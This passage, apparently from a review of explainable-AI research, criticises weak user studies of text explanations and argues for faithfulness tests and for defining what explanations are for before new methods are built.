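More user studies would not help much if they were badly designed. Pičulin and colleagues argue that the current state of user studies is holding the field back. They report that most of the studies in the 607 papers they examined have serious weaknesses, including too little information to reproduce the study, no discussion of limitations, no baseline comparison and no placebo explanations. Most are also far removed from the users and situations the explanations are meant for.

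A baseline shows how well people do without the explanation. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information, for example because the highlighted words are random. The placebo is needed because people may react to simply being given an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues cite van der Waa and others, who observed that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

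Suppose people make the right decision 70% of the time with an AI's advice alone, 74% with a placebo explanation and 75% with a real one. Without the placebo condition, researchers would credit the explanation with a five-point improvement. But the real explanation's content accounts for only one of those points. The other four might come from people taking more time when there is something to read.

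Few of the user experiments on text explanations described earlier would meet all these standards. Bansal and colleagues used a strong baseline, the AI's advice with its confidence, but did not test random highlighting. The study of fake product reviews compared two kinds of explanation without a group that saw neither. The HotpotQA ratings included a kind of placebo, random facts shown with correct answers. People rated those explanations very low, so showing them just any sentences was not enough to satisfy them.

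The choice of participants is another weakness. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers had recruited students, although the intended users of such explanations may be pilots, doctors or security experts. When experts did take part, there were sometimes only two or three. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many also left out the participants' education, expertise or relationship to the researchers, so readers cannot tell whether participants had a reason to rate the explanations favorably.

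Small samples are a bigger problem when researchers draw broad conclusions from them. Of 220 user studies of explainable AI published between 2012 and 2022, most gave no reason for their sample size, and most of the papers generalised beyond the population they had studied. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with their cultural background and with the task, so ratings from American crowd workers may not apply to users elsewhere, even if the explanation is translated perfectly.

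The questions can also be too easy. Suh and colleagues describe many evaluations that only asked whether something was explainable, or that compared a new explanation with an obviously worse one, for example one with grammatical errors. Almost any method would pass such a test, but a paper that used one still counts among the 0.7%.

Weak studies probably make explanations look better than they are. Across experiments on AI-assisted decisions, people do better with an AI's advice and explanations than with no help, but the explanations add little beyond the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains. An automatic test that measures the right thing may therefore be more informative than a poor user study.

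### What people cannot judge

The best argument for automatic scores is that people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with heatmaps for an image a model classified as a bird. If the heatmap highlights irrelevant parts of the image, the model may have relied on them, or the explanation method may have failed. If it highlights the bird, the model and the explanation may both be sound, or the model may be flawed and the explanation may fail to show it. Someone who judges by what looks sensible would get only one of these four cases right, the one where both are sound.

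With text, too, most readers would reject an explanation that highlights only a full stop, but if the classifier does rely on punctuation, the explanation has revealed an important fault. Deletion tests like ERASER's are imperfect, but they can detect such reliance because their results depend on the model rather than on what readers expect.

This argument does not apply to F1, BLEU or BLEURT, which cannot measure faithfulness either. Borrowed metrics can be justified only by their low cost and by how well they predict something that matters to users.

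### Definitions before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing explanation methods before deciding what they should achieve. They found a formal definition of the goal in only 11% of the machine learning papers. They want researchers to state what an explanation is for, which properties it needs for that purpose, how to test for those properties and what a user can do with the result. For example, an explanation that highlights a lesion in a mammogram may be correct but of little use to a radiologist who has already found the lesion and needs to know what to do next.

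They do not call for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research that studies the inner workings of models mainly for scientific understanding. Their criticism applies to methods that claim to help users or other people affected by a system. The exemption is reasonable, since a physicist does not need a user study to show that a theory is correct. It also has a small effect on the count, because 19% of the 617 papers were mainly about reverse-engineering models' internal mechanisms. Excluding them would raise the share of papers with a user study only from 11% to about 13%, even if none of them had one.

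The exemption can be hard to apply. A paper may study a model's internal features for scientific reasons and also suggest that engineers could use them to find faults. By Moshkovitz and colleagues' reasoning, that suggestion would need evidence that engineers find more faults when they use the features than when they don't.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that good theory often follows practice. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone could explain why they worked, so a definition of a good explanation might also emerge from trying many methods. They reply that neural networks had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of their predictions. Explanation research has no equivalent, so developers cannot tell which attempts are improvements. This reply is convincing when the goal is to benefit users, but less so for narrow tasks such as finding evidence,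 where supporting-fact F1 does measure progress.

Like Schuff and colleagues, they would keep an automatic score only if researchers first show that it predicts how well people do a particular task with the explanations. Researchers should then use the score only for that task. To test scores for checking HotpotQA answers, for example, researchers could measure how often people correctly accept or reject answers from a range of systems, then see whether recall of the gold facts predicts this better than F1 does.
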